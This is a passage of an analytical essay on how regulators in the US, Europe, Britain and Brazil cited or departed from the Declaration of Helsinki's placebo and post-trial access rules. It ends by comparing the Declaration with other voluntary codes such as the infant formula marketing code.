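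This seems a stronger reason than confusion, but it doesn't fully explain the decision. The 1989 text contained neither paragraph, but its promise of the "best proven" treatment, read literally, restricts placebos at least as much as paragraph 29 does. The FDA had accepted placebo trials under that text for 17 years. One explanation is that nobody insisted on the literal reading until the dispute over the AZT trials, after which the looser reading became harder to defend.

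Other commenters asked why the agency could not require both standards. The FDA answered that GCP already protected participants and that other American rules covered some of what GCP lacked. Investigators had to disclose their financial interests, for example, and a 2007 law provided for a public database of certain trial results.

One commenter warned that if the United States dismissed the Declaration, other countries would do the same. The FDA replied that the European Union hadn't adopted it as a binding standard either, because its 2001 clinical trials directive mentioned the Declaration only in the preamble. The FDA was right about that directive but left out a later one from the European Commission. Article 3 of *Commission Directive 2005/28/EC* (2005) required trials to follow the 1996 version of the Declaration.

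The FDA also dropped the link to local law. It pointed out that host countries could still stop a trial that broke their rules, and that companies following E6 had to obey local law. Lurie and Wolfe worried that companies that saw the United States as their main market might be willing to break the law in less important ones. They had a point, because the old rule had made access to the American market depend on obeying any national law that was stricter than the Declaration.

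### What good clinical practice leaves out

The first principle of E6 is that trials should follow ethical principles "that have their origin in the Declaration of Helsinki" and are consistent with GCP and local regulations. It doesn't specify a version of the Declaration, and because of the consistency requirement, a new duty in the Declaration does not automatically become a duty under E6. The 2025 edition, E6(R3), keeps this wording. The FDA's own definition of GCP doesn't mention the Declaration.

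In Public Citizen's *U.S. Exceptionalism Comes to Research Ethics* (2005), a comment in the *Lancet*, Lurie and the Brazilian physician Dirceu Greco listed what E6 omitted: conflicts of interest, publication of results, and treatment for participants and their communities after a trial. Global Bioethics Blog's *The FDA ditches the Declaration of Helsinki* (2008) added the duty to test new drugs against the best current treatment, and called GCP "ethics-lite". *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* (2008), a trade newsletter article, reported the further objection that GCP lacked the Declaration's requirement that the population in which research took place stand to benefit.

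The gap on placebos was narrower than these lists suggest, because the ICH has a separate guideline, E10, on choosing a comparison group. Under E10, a placebo is generally inappropriate where an existing treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm. That is close to the limit the World Medical Association adopted in 2008. However, E10 is only guidance, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Lurie and Greco complained that the FDA defended placebo groups in developing countries even for treatable, life-threatening conditions. The FDA put nothing in place of paragraph 30, which covered post-trial access.

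The critics also compared who wrote the two texts. Lurie and Greco contrasted the Association's 82 national medical associations with the six parties that negotiated the ICH guidelines, the regulators and drug industries of three regions. The FDA counted 27 countries in the ICH, but only by listing all 25 members of the European Union separately. It also noted that the ICH invites public comments on its drafts. But developing countries, where most of the disputed trials took place, had votes in the Association and none in the ICH.

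Goodyear, Lemmens and colleagues (2009) argued in *Does the FDA have the authority to trump the Declaration of Helsinki?* that the agency was inconsistent to reject the Declaration because outsiders might change it, yet accept GCP, which outsiders might also change. The FDA had anticipated this objection. It had declined to write E6 into the regulation because outsiders might change it, and had used its own shorter definition of GCP, which a trial that follows E6 will satisfy. Their better argument was that citing a fixed version of the Declaration had caused no substantial problems so far, and that the FDA could have continued to do so.

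There is little evidence that the switch changed how companies ran trials. The FDA interviewed seven companies that had submitted foreign trials without INDs between 1998 and 2001, and all seven said they already followed GCP. The agency expected the extra work to be mostly documentation, taking up to 32 hours per trial. At $30 an hour for 575 trials, that came to about $552,000 a year industry-wide. The sample was small, and the companies were describing their own conduct to their regulator. But drug companies usually want approval in several countries, so they had good reason to follow a standard that Europe and Japan also recognised.

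It is also unclear how much protection participants lost. In explaining the rule, the FDA gave no example of a study it had rejected for breaching the Declaration. If it rarely or never did so, the old requirement probably worked mainly as a deterrent, and the effect of removing it would be hard to detect in any published record. Lurie told the newsletter that ethics committees would now have to raise questions about placebos and post-trial treatment themselves. He doubted that they would, because they tended to defer to local investigators.

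The FDA moved more slowly on medical devices. It kept to the 1983 version of the Declaration for more than three decades, through five revisions. A rule published in 2018 and effective from February 2019 then required GCP for foreign device trials too.

### Europe's references

A 1975 European directive on testing medicines had come to require trials to follow "the current revision" of the Declaration. The European standard therefore changed when the Association voted in Edinburgh, without a decision by any European institution.

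That left the European medicines agency with a problem that the FDA did not have. In June 2001, three months after the FDA's guidance, the agency, then called EMEA, published a statement accepting that a strict interpretation of paragraph 29 appeared to rule out placebos wherever an authorised treatment existed (EMEA, 2001). It argued that this would harm public health, citing the problem of assay sensitivity, which larger trials do not solve. And if every new drug had to beat an existing one instead, Europe might reject a drug that worked equally well and had fewer side effects.

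The agency's main condition was that the placebo period must not add any risk of irreversible harm, which was stricter than the Association's 2002 note. Patients also had to consent in writing and be free to withdraw and receive conventional treatment, and the agency said the same standards should apply to trials abroad. Lenk and Hoppe, in *Research governance in placebo-controlled trials*, question whether the European and ICH positions fit the Declaration, and point out that neither body deals directly with research ethics.

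Meanwhile, European legislators had returned to citing a specific version of the Declaration. The European Union's *Directive 2001/20/EC* (2001), adopted in April, six months after Edinburgh, describes the protection of human rights in trials as reflected "for instance" in the 1996 version. The description appears in a recital, one of the explanatory statements that precede the binding articles. The drafters may have kept the version that was current when the Commission proposed the directive in 1997. The standing committee of European doctors' associations, CPME (2002), objected to the same reference in a later Commission text and called the 2000 version important progress. The Commission nevertheless made the 1996 version binding in 2005.

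By specifying the 1996 version, European law avoided paragraph 30 and kept the old distinction between treatment-related and purely scientific research, but it was still bound by the placebo rule, which that version already contained. After 2005, European law therefore required trials to follow a text that was, on paper, stricter on placebos than the Association's current one, while the medicines agency's published position was that placebo trials must continue. The agency's interpretation of the Declaration probably mattered more than which version the law specified.

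European regulators also seem to have enforced the reference to the Declaration unevenly. The law was looser for trials outside the Union, requiring only that they follow the ethical principles reflected, "for example", in the Declaration. CPME (2008) complained that applicants did not always meet even this standard, and urged regulators to stop accepting data from trials that fell short of it.

When the European Union replaced its 2001 directive, it again cited a specific version of the Declaration. Recital 80 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) describes the new law as in line with the 2008 version, although the World Medical Association had issued another revision six months earlier. By April 2026 the Union had amended the regulation only twice, both times in 2022, and the preamble still referred to the 2008 version, which the Association had since revised twice.

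### How a dated reference works

If a regulator's rule cites a dated version of the Declaration of Helsinki, companies can legally keep following that version after the Association adds a duty the regulator dislikes. The regulator can still truthfully say that its trials must comply with the Declaration, without having to vote against the new duty or explain what is wrong with it. Keeping the old version requires no decision, whereas adopting the revision requires somebody to draft an amendment, consult on it and get it approved, which once took the FDA almost four years.

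When a regulation cites the Declaration without specifying a version, each revision applies unless the regulator acts. This may be why the European agency published a two-page defence of placebos in 2001, while the FDA's guidance that year did not discuss placebos.

| Rule | Version cited | Newest version at the time |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug rule, 1975 | 1964 | 1964 |
| FDA drug rule, 1981 | 1975 | 1975 |
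| FDA device rule, 1986 | 1983 | 1983 |
| FDA drug rule, 1991 | 1989 | 1989 |
| European directive on trials, 2001 | 1996, in a recital | 2000 |
| European Commission directive, 2005 | 1996, in a binding article | 2000, with two notes |
| FDA drug rule, 2008 | None | 2000, with two notes |
| European regulation, 2014 | 2008, in a recital | 2013 |
| FDA device rule, 2018 | None | 2013 |
| British regulations, in force 2026 | The principles, undated | 2024 |

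Until 1991 the FDA adopted the newest version of the Declaration, but after that it fell behind. Every European law in the table that cites a dated version cites one that had already been replaced when the law was adopted.

Lawmakers have reasonable grounds for citing a specific version of the Declaration. As Goodyear and colleagues acknowledge, a legislature cannot commit itself without reservation to whatever amendments an outside body may make. An undated reference would let the Association's delegates change a country's law. Citing a fixed version can also protect participants, since a rule tied to the 1996 text did not change when the Association loosened its position on placebos in 2002.

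### British law since 2026

Britain has tried a third approach with *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, which took effect on 28 April 2026. They require every drug trial to comply with the principles of the Declaration, except where these contravene the regulations. *Navigating the new landscape*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, explains that trials must also follow the principles of E6 as the ICH updates them. Britain has thus accepted for E6 the kind of automatically updating reference that the FDA refused. *The UK Clinical Trials regulations and Good Clinical Practice (GCP) are changing*, a set of official training slides by Johnston and Bachu (2025), presents the change as a move to the 2025 edition of E6.

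The British drug regulator, the MHRA, explains the exception in its guidance *Declaration of Helsinki and Clinical Trial Regulations alignment* (2026). The first edition, published in January, referred to specific versions of the Declaration in its section on placebos. The MHRA removed those references in April after feedback, saying that it expects compliance with the principles and not with a particular version.

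The guidance lists three areas where the Declaration and the British regulations may conflict. Two of them, placebo use and post-trial access, are old disputes. The Declaration allows a placebo in place of a proven treatment only if there are compelling methodological reasons and no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. The British regulations require a scientifically sound trial, approval by an ethics committee, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, and participants who know they may receive a placebo. The Declaration also requires arrangements for post-trial access, which the regulations do not. The third area is urgent safety measures, which British law lets a company take before an ethics committee has approved them.

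Only the third looks like a real contradiction, because waiting for the committee could delay a measure that patients need. In the other two, a company can obey both texts by following the stricter one, so the Declaration does not seem to contravene the regulations. The MHRA tells companies to aim to follow both. But it also expects them to put British law first, and to record their reasons, wherever strict adherence to the Declaration would undermine statutory safeguards "or operational feasibility". The reference to feasibility goes further than the exception in the regulations as the MHRA describes it. A company that finds post-trial access impractical could well rely on that wording, whichever version of the Declaration is current.

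## Brazil's refusal of the 2008 text and the revisions of 2013 and 2024

Regulators in the United States and Europe had handled the 2000 Declaration mostly by citing an older version or another standard. In May 2007, the World Medical Association's Council asked a workgroup to write the two notes, on placebos and on post-trial access, into the body of the Declaration, and to add anything else that had come up since 2000. The medical associations of Germany, Japan and Sweden supplied members, as did those of Brazil and South Africa, which had opposed the compromises at Edinburgh.

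### The vote in Seoul

John Williams, the Association's ethics director, led the drafting. The group published the first draft in October 2007, collected comments from the FDA and others, and held meetings in Helsinki, Cairo and São Paulo. It circulated its final version in early September 2008, about six weeks before the General Assembly met in Seoul. The sustained opposition that Kuroyanagi describes concerned a single provision, in the new paragraph 32.

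That paragraph required researchers to test a new treatment against the best current proven one, with two exceptions. Everyone accepted the first, which allowed a placebo where no proven treatment existed. The second allowed a placebo even where a proven treatment existed, if "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons" made it necessary and the patients on placebo would face no risk of serious or irreversible harm.

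Under the 2002 note, methodological reasons were enough to justify a placebo, and the limit on harm applied only to trials of minor conditions. Paragraph 32 joined the two with "and", so sponsors had to meet both. A sponsor testing a drug for a dangerous heart condition could have relied on the note, but not on paragraph 32 if patients on placebo might die. The sponsors of the AZT trials could not have relied on the new paragraph either, because HIV infection in a baby is serious and irreversible. Sponsors studying minor conditions now needed a methodological reason as well as an assurance of safety.

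Brazil and South Africa still opposed the second exception in the Medical Ethics Committee, the Council and the Assembly, and asked the Association to delete it. They compared it with paragraph 29 as adopted in 2000, which most people read as a ban on placebos wherever a proven treatment existed. Paragraph 32 was clearly stricter than the 2002 note. Whether the 2008 text weakened the Declaration therefore depended on whether the note counted as part of it, and the Association had left both paragraph 29 and the note in place for six years.

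Edson de Oliveira Andrade, president of Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM), which regulates the country's doctors, spoke against the change in Seoul. *The placebo and the Declaration of Pachuca* (Schlemper Junior, 2014) reprints his speech. Andrade asked what scientific evidence justified relaxing the standard, and answered that there was "only silence". This was a fair challenge to anyone who claimed there was new evidence, but it did not really answer the case for placebos, which rested mainly on assay sensitivity.

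In the Assembly, the American Medical Association proposed adding the sentence "Extreme care must be taken to avoid abuse of this option." The 2002 note had contained a similar warning. With the addition, the text won the three-quarters majority it needed, though Brazil and South Africa still did not agree to it. It is unclear whether the sentence changed any votes. It set no test and did not specify who had to take care, and Schlemper Junior dismisses it as useless.

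The post-trial clause seems to have caused less trouble in Seoul, although the workgroup rewrote it too. The workgroup moved the duty to describe post-trial arrangements from the 2004 note into the paragraph on research protocols. It also replaced the old promise of access with a statement that participants were "entitled" to learn the outcome of the study and to share any benefits from it, such as access to the successful treatment or "other appropriate care or benefits". Kuroyanagi thought the word "entitled" might cause problems. For patients, the list of alternatives was probably the weaker part, since someone who loses an effective drug may get little from another benefit.

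### Brazil's two responses

Before the vote, Brazil's National Health Council (Conselho Nacional de Saúde), which supervises research ethics, had set out its position in *Resolução CNS Nº 404* (2008), dated 1 August. The health minister ratified the resolution, and the government published it in late September. The resolution proposed withdrawing both notes and keeping the 2000 wording of both clauses. The Council argued that the notes had made it easier to treat volunteers differently according to where they lived and what they could afford. It saw no ethical justification for the industry's resistance to post-trial access, because a volunteer with a chronic illness could not continue treatment without such access. It also wanted a wider discussion of access for everyone who might benefit, including a commitment by companies to sell in Brazil whatever they had tested on Brazilians.

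The resolution failed as a proposal to the World Medical Association in October, but Brazilian researchers treated it as a rule at home. *The new Declaration of Helsinki and the use of placebo*, a set of slides by Sousa, Franco-Ghiraldini and colleagues for a World Medical Association meeting, describes it as Brazil's official ban. The Council repealed the resolution in 2012, but Kurihara and colleagues still wrote in 2024 that Brazilian law required what the 2000 version had proposed on post-trial access.

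Brazil froze on an old version of the Declaration, as the FDA did with the 1989 text, but Brazil did so to preserve the two clauses of 2000, which the FDA wanted to avoid.

The second response came from the CFM, which had adopted the Declaration as a guide for Brazilian doctors in 1975 and was, according to Schlemper Junior, the first national body to support it. On 23 October 2008, five days after the Assembly closed, the CFM barred doctors from any involvement in research that used a placebo where an effective treatment existed. The following year it added the ban to its code of medical ethics as Article 106, so a doctor who ignored it risked a disciplinary case.

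Read literally, this ban covered even trials that added a placebo to the standard drug. The CFM replaced its 2009 code with one that took effect on 1 May 2019, according to its comparison of the two codes, *Quadro Preliminar* (2020). The new code forbids only research that uses a placebo alone where an effective method exists, according to *Novo código de ética médica entra em vigor na próxima terça-feira*, a report in the newspaper A Gazeta do Amapá.

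The CFM, which regulates doctors, and the National Health Council both rejected the 2008 text. The Brazilian Medical Association, a voluntary body, accepted it after the vote, calling it solid and up to date. In 2013 the association argued that Brazil should follow other countries that do research.

Sousa and colleagues also disagreed with the ban. They called both the international drug-trial guidelines and the Brazilian position "radicalisms" and presented the Declaration as the common ground between them. Their best example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the 1980s. Doctors commonly gave heart patients drugs to prevent dangerous rhythms, and comparison with a placebo group showed that the drugs were killing some patients. A rule that forbids placebos wherever an accepted treatment exists could prevent such a discovery. Defenders of the ban could reply that the drugs had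 been proven only to suppress irregular heartbeats, not to save lives. That seems right, but it makes the ban depend heavily on who decides what counts as proven.

### Placebo trials after the ban

Rubenich, Heck and colleagues (2015), in *The use of placebos in phase III clinical trials in Brazil*, checked whether the CFM's rule had made a difference. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public trial register, for phase III drug trials with sites in Brazil. Phase III trials are the large ones companies usually run before seeking approval. They compared the number of these trials that used a placebo in the five years before 2008 with the number in the five years after.

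| Trials registered in Brazil | Used a placebo, 2003–2007 | Used a placebo, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All phase III drug trials | 167 of 392 (43%) | 271 of 615 (44%) |
| Paid for by drug companies | 162 of 361 (45%) | 228 of 513 (44%) |
| Paid for by others | 5 of 31 (16%) | 43 of 102 (42%) |
| Type 2 diabetes | 20 of 45 (44%) | 25 of 39 (64%) |
| High blood pressure | 6 of 15 (40%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |

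(The paper gives 44 instead of 43 as the total for other sponsors after the ban, but its yearly figures add up to 43.)

The overall share hardly changed. The only statistically significant change was the rise among non-industry sponsors, such as universities and public bodies, and the first figure for that group is based on five trials. Rubenich and colleagues concluded that the ban had been ineffective and that the Declaration's position had prevailed.

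This conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The researchers counted every trial with a placebo, including those that gave it on top of an active drug, so the figures don't show how many trials denied patients an effective treatment. Cancer accounted for 23% of the placebo trials, more than any other group of diseases, and cancer patients in such trials usually receive standard treatment as well. Diabetes trials often work the same way.

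The figures do put some limit on what the ban could have achieved. If a third of the placebo trials before 2008 had been of the kind the CFM most objected to, and doctors had then refused all of them, the share of trials using a placebo would have fallen from 43% to about 33%. It did not fall nearly that much. If only one in ten had been of that kind, full compliance would have lowered the share by less than 3 points, which other trials could easily have hidden. The comparison also has no control country, and the register was changing. Medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and the number of Brazilian trials on the register rose from 35 in 2004 to 110 in 2005.

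The lack of known enforcement is a more direct reason to doubt the ban's effect. As of 2014, Schlemper Junior, who co-wrote the trial count, knew of no complaint or disciplinary case over placebos. He cites trials of type 2 diabetes, which has many effective drug treatments, as the clearest sign that researchers were ignoring the code. He explains that multinational companies write their protocols abroad and Brazilian specialists only decide whether to take part. The CFM could punish those specialists but had no power over the companies. Some Brazilian research groups had warned that the ban would make placebo research in the country unviable, but the numbers did not support that prediction either.

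### Declarations from Latin America

Salud y Fármacos' *The Buenos Aires Declaration on Ethics and Clinical Trials* (2008), one of two texts from that year named after Buenos Aires, came out of a workshop in May, five months before the Seoul vote. It called for trials to compare new drugs with the best available methods, but accepted a placebo in "exceptional qualified circumstances" where its use was indispensable, even if another treatment existed. It set no limit on harm, so on that point it was looser than the text the Assembly adopted in October. Evidently, not all Latin American critics of the drug industry were committed to an absolute ban before Seoul.

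The second text came from CONFEMEL, a confederation of medical bodies from 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries, which met in Buenos Aires that November. CONFEMEL harshly criticised the Seoul changes, especially for what it saw as a double standard between rich and poor countries, and promised to press governments not to apply them. Redbioética/UNESCO, a regional bioethics network, responded to the changes on placebos and sponsors' obligations in its *Carta de Córdoba sobre Ética en Investigaciones con Seres Humanos* (2008), which described access to health care as a fundamental right that must not be subordinated to other interests.

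CONFEMEL returned to the subject in Pachuca, Mexico, in November 2013, a month after the World Medical Association had revised the Declaration again. Bodies from 13 Latin American countries, with Spain as a guest, unanimously rejected any research that used a placebo where a proven medicine existed. They asked governments not to authorise or fund drugs that companies had tested in this way, and objected to the new paragraph on informed consent. One bioethicist proposed that Latin America abandon the Declaration and write its own, but the Pachuca signatories acknowledged that their members had achieved some changes in the revision and committed themselves to getting the rest of the wording changed.

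### Brazil's 2024 law

Brazil now restricts placebos by law, which is much harder to ignore than a declaration. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 14874* (2024), which President Lula signed in May 2024, governs research with human subjects. Article 21 allows a placebo alone only where no proven method of prevention, diagnosis or treatment exists, and only if the risks do not outweigh the benefits of taking part. Researchers who combine a placebo with another treatment must still give patients the best treatment available or the one in the health ministry's guidelines. The law makes no exception for methodological reasons. Brazil's position on placebos is therefore still essentially that of the 2000 Declaration, sixteen years after the Seoul vote.

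The law is also firmer on post-trial access than the World Medical Association has ever been, because it specifies who pays. Before a trial starts, the sponsor and researcher must give the ethics committee a plan explaining whether participants will need the drug afterwards. When the trial ends, the researcher assesses each participant individually, consulting the sponsor and the participant. If the experimental drug is the best treatment for that person, the sponsor must supply it free.

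The sponsor can stop supplying the drug only for listed reasons, and must justify the decision to the ethics committee. The reasons include a cure, a satisfactory alternative, a serious adverse reaction and the arrival of the drug in the public health service. If the company can no longer make the drug, it has to provide an equivalent or better one. The most contested reason was a time limit of five years after the drug goes on sale in Brazil. The president vetoed it, and Congress restored it in June 2025. The law firm Demarest welcomed the vote in a note to clients, *Nova Lei de Pesquisas Clinicas* (2025), arguing that an unlimited duty had made Brazil much less attractive for trials of innovative drugs.

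The limit makes a large difference to the cost. Suppose that 500 people in a diabetes trial need the drug for another 20 years, and that the company puts it on sale in Brazil two years after the trial. The company might have to provide 10,000 patient-years of treatment without the limit, but at most 3,500 with it. The five years don't begin until the drug is on sale, though, so the limit doesn't help a company that tests a drug in Brazil and never sells it there.

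Enforcement still seems to fall more heavily on doctors than on companies. Anyone who breaks the law commits an ethical offence, which professional councils such as the CFM can punish, and civil or criminal penalties may also apply. A separate article adds public health penalties for breaching certain provisions. It covers the general duties of sponsors and researchers and the rules of good clinical practice, but not the article on placebos or the main articles on post-trial supply. Ethics committees may turn out to matter more than any of these penalties, because they can prevent breaches by refusing to approve a trial.

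### The revisions of 2013 and 2024

Brazil hosted the 2013 Assembly, in Fortaleza. The World Medical Association kept the structure of the placebo paragraph and changed three details, which Skierka and Michels consider minor. It replaced "any risk" of serious harm with "additional risks" from not receiving the best proven treatment, a sensible correction because patients with a serious illness face some risk of serious harm whatever they receive. The Association dropped "current" from "best current proven intervention". It also extended the exception beyond placebos to any treatment less effective than the best one, so a trial could use the second- or third-best drug as its comparison under the same conditions.

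This extension loosened the rule for weaker active treatments, which matters most in countries where patients cannot get the best drug. Schlemper Junior's view that it created unlimited possibilities for using placebos is an overstatement, because the limit on harm still applied. In 2024 the Association kept the two conditions of methodological need and no additional serious harm.

The clause on post-trial access changed more.

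| Text | Who must act | What participants should get |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Nobody named; the protocol must describe the arrangements | A share in the benefits, such as the treatment, other care or other benefits |
| 2013 | Sponsors, researchers and host governments | Access to a beneficial treatment they still need |
| 2024 | Sponsors and researchers arrange it; they, health systems or governments provide it | The same, if the treatment is reasonably safe and no ethics committee has approved an exception |
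| Brazilian law, 2024 | The sponsor | Free supply of the experimental drug if it is the best treatment for that person, until a listed reason to stop applies |

In 2013 the Association called on governments for the first time to take responsibility for post-trial access (Palacios, 2013, *Post-trial access and the new version of the Declaration of Helsinki*). Palacios, who managed clinical trials at the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo, thought it realistic to admit that researchers could not provide access alone. For months after a trial ends, a researcher may not know which patients took the drug and which took the placebo. The drug may fail overall even if it seems to have helped one patient, or the company may stop making it. Only the sponsor has the full safety data, and governments are better placed than doctors to negotiate prices. Palacios also worried that a promise of free medicine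 for life might induce people to join a trial against their better judgement.

Naming three parties was a weakness because each could wait for the others. Governments had no vote on the text, and the 2013 version was still addressed primarily to physicians. The 2024 text is clearer because it requires sponsors and researchers to make the arrangements before the trial, although a sponsor can comply by arranging for a public health service to provide the drug. A month before the draft was adopted, Kurihara and colleagues accepted that it strengthened cooperation but objected to letting ethics committees approve exceptions. Brazil's law gives committees a similar role but limits the reasons a sponsor can offer for an exception.

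The Association also consulted more widely in 2024. It held two comment periods, compared with a single two-month period in spring 2013. By its own count, the workgroup drew on 19 countries, including Brazil, South Africa, Uruguay and Nigeria, up from five in 2008. Brazil and South Africa, the two countries that had opposed the Seoul text, hosted meetings on placebos in São Paulo and on post-trial access in Johannesburg.

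Broader consultation did not always produce a more demanding text. The first public draft described "social value" as the ultimate goal of research on people, which would have pressed researchers to ask whether a trial would benefit its host community. Kurihara and colleagues supported the idea, but the Association deleted it from the second draft after complaints that it was vague. Yet in the two disputed clauses the Association kept "compelling" reasons and "serious" harm, which are also vague, presumably because nobody could agree on more exact wording.

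### What regulators said they followed

Skierka and Michels surveyed national drug regulators on how they used the 2008 text of the Declaration. Between November 2012 and March 2014 they tried to contact 103 regulators, by email and then by telephone, and reached 93. Of the 42 that replied, 32 completed the questionnaire and 10 declined, mostly because they did not think they were the right authority to answer.

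Of the 32 countries, all but Canada, which had not adopted the Declaration, and the United States ticked the box to say it was relevant. Austria ticked it but told the researchers that it was not bound by the Declaration. Twenty-two countries said they followed the latest version. Namibia and Zimbabwe used the 2000 text, Uganda used the 2002 one, and Tanzania listed four versions.

The European answers are hard to reconcile with European law. The European Medicines Agency and seven national regulators in the Union, including those of Ireland, Hungary and the Netherlands, said they followed the latest version. At the time, a European directive required trials to follow the 1996 version. Only Germany and the Czech Republic mentioned it. Officials may have used the newest text because it was the easiest to find, in which case practice had moved on to newer versions while the law still required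 the 1996 one.

Regulators who cited the same paragraph also read it differently. When asked to define "serious harm", 14 named lasting disability and 12 named life-threatening events, but only six included a stay in hospital. The question was open-ended, and most regulators left out death, which they surely count as serious harm, so an omission doesn't prove that a regulator would exclude something. It is less clear whether those that left out hospital stays would count them. If some countries do and others don't, a placebo trial in asthma or depression could be acceptable in one country and not in another.

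Regulators disagreed more about "methodological reasons". Germany, Ghana, the United States and the European agency cited assay sensitivity. Japan, Zimbabwe and the United Arab Emirates accepted no methodological reason for a placebo if an effective treatment existed. Botswana and Uganda said that the cost of the existing treatment could justify a placebo, which was close to the argument that had started the dispute in the 1990s. To prevent abuse, most relied on ethics committees or scrutiny of the protocol, while the British regulator reported no measures.

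The survey has serious gaps. Two-thirds of the regulators the researchers reached did not complete it, and those that cared about the Declaration were probably more likely to answer. The 32 do not include Brazil, South Africa or any country in South Asia. Skierka and Michels also admit that letting people tick several boxes made some answers impossible to interpret.

### Whether the code broke

People who think the Declaration broke can point first to the adopters it lost. Kuroyanagi writes that the 2000 version went practically unused worldwide after the FDA's 2001 guidance. The FDA dropped the Declaration for drug trials in the month of the Seoul vote. Brazil has written a stricter placebo rule into law, and some regulators still work from older texts.

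Skierka and Michels defend the other view, that the Declaration was flexible enough to survive. They call it the most widely accepted guideline on medical research, and consider its open wording natural for a guidance document that sets a minimum and lets local regulators adapt it. On this account, Brazil's ban doesn't threaten the Declaration, because a country can protect participants more than it requires. Even in its opposition, Brazil stayed loyal to an earlier version, and the Pachuca signatories wanted to amend the Declaration, not leave it. Other ethical guidelines, including those on good clinical practice, still cite it.

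A company that wanted to compare a new hay-fever drug with a placebo could not run the same trial everywhere. Judging by their survey answers, Argentina and Britain could accept the trial because the disease is not life-threatening, while Cuba, Ghana and Malaysia always required standard treatment for the comparison group. All five said that they followed the latest Declaration, yet they shared a rule only against trials in which patients on placebo might die. In Brazil the hay-fever trial would now be illegal.

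The 2008 revision did not mend the fracture in the Declaration. American officials told Skierka and Michels that the new version had "largely repaired" the ban on placebos they saw in the 2000 text, yet the FDA did not return to the Declaration. By then the FDA had a standard it preferred, so a better paragraph on placebos gave it little reason to revise its regulations. Brazil's regulators had not accepted the wording that satisfied the Americans.

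Still, the case that the Declaration has survived is stronger than a list of departures suggests. Most of the regulators who answered the survey claimed to use the newest text though no law required it, and Britain has since made the Declaration's principles a legal requirement for drug trials. Regulators agree on fairly little about placebos and post-trial access, and Britain's regulator has had to explain how its rules on these fit with the Declaration. They agree much more on consent and independent review, which hardly anyone in these disputes proposed to give up.

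## Three codes outside medical research: infant formula, chemicals and banking

The Declaration of Helsinki combined ambiguous clauses, repeated revision and dependence on outsiders for enforcement, so its history alone isn't enough to tell which mattered most. Three other voluntary codes help a little, because they differ on each point. The World Health Organization's 1981 code on marketing infant formula still has its original text. The American chemical industry has kept its Responsible Care programme since the late 1980s by changing it. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks that promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they finance, lasted four and a half years.

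| | Infant formula code | Responsible Care | Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could revise it | Governments, at WHO's annual assembly | The industry's trade association | Member banks, by vote |
| Disputed terms | Limits on advertising and on company information | "Ongoing reduction" of pollution, by no stated amount | The 1.5°C limit, and what banks may finance in the meantime |
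| Enforcement hooks | National laws | Loss of association membership; outside audits from 2005 | Removal from the public list of members |
| Rival standards | National laws that adopt only part of the code | ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management | The Science Based Targets initiative's standard; each bank's own targets |
| Outcome | Original text in use, unevenly applied | Still running, with little sign of lower pollution | Closed in October 2025 |

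### Infant formula

The formula code followed a controversy over the Swiss food company Nestlé's aggressive marketing of formula (Snopes, 2018). In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member governments, asked WHO's director-general to prepare a code. He was to consult governments and "all other parties concerned", according to the introduction to WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (1981).

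The Assembly adopted the code on 21 May 1981. A note to the reprint of the WHO's *Assembly Resolution on a Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* (1981) gives the vote as 118 to 1, with Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstaining. The United States cast the opposing vote, a position the House of Representatives condemned by 301 to 100. *Infant Formula*, a hostile article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the code as a ban on all formula advertising combined with government control of information about infant feeding.

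If the Assembly had required unanimity, the American vote would have stopped the code or forced the drafters to weaken it. The Assembly could outvote the United States but could not make it comply, because the code only makes recommendations to governments.

The Assembly has kept the 1981 text and added to it. WHO's *Maternal, infant and young child nutrition* (2023), a report to its executive board, describes the code as "updated through subsequent related Health Assembly resolutions". According to WHO's summary page, *International Code of Marketing of Breast-Milk Substitutes and Subsequent Resolutions*, the resolutions "clarify or extend" the code. WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, assess a country's law against both the original code and the later resolutions. The World Medical Association's notes of clarification also added to an existing text, but they weakened the paragraphs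 they explained.

Adding resolutions has two advantages over rewriting. The Assembly votes on each addition separately, so a quarrel over one doesn't reopen the rest. When American delegates objected to a new resolution on breastfeeding in 2018, the 1981 text was not up for revision. Governments also have no superseded version to keep citing. But national laws can still freeze, since a law from the 1980s contains nothing from later resolutions unless the legislature amends it.

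The code is enforced through national law, and the governments that vote on its text can also legislate. This is a large difference from the Declaration, which doctors' associations write. Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024), a trade news report, gives WHO's count that by March 2024, 146 countries, with 91% of the world's births, had put at least some of the code into law. That was up from 136 in UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2020).

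| Laws in March 2024 | Countries | Share of 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially aligned with the code | 33 | 17% |
| Moderately aligned | 40 | 21% |
| Some provisions | 73 | 38% |
| None | 48 | 25% |

The total of 146 therefore overstates how far countries have written the code into law. In 121 countries, a formula company can probably do much of what the code forbids without breaking any law.

Counting laws also doesn't show how companies behave. In 2020 UNICEF reported that countries were still failing to protect parents from misleading information. Forty-five years after the vote, WHO's latest status report, *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), calls inappropriate marketing "a significant public health concern". Both judgements come from the code's sponsors, and neither gives a rate of breaches. But the sponsors have little reason to exaggerate the failure of their own code,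 except perhaps to press for stronger laws. The 2026 report also associates stronger laws with higher rates of breastfeeding. The laws may have helped, or they may be easier to pass in countries where more women breastfeed.

By a strict definition the formula code has fractured, because governments apply different national rules and a quarter of them have none. In one respect it has held together better than the Declaration, because it is always clear which version a country means. Stricter national laws are consistent with the code, since the Assembly adopted it as a minimum.

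### Responsible Care and its first studies

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most Americans did not distinguish between its companies. Nash, who has studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes emerge only in industries that the public and government distrust.

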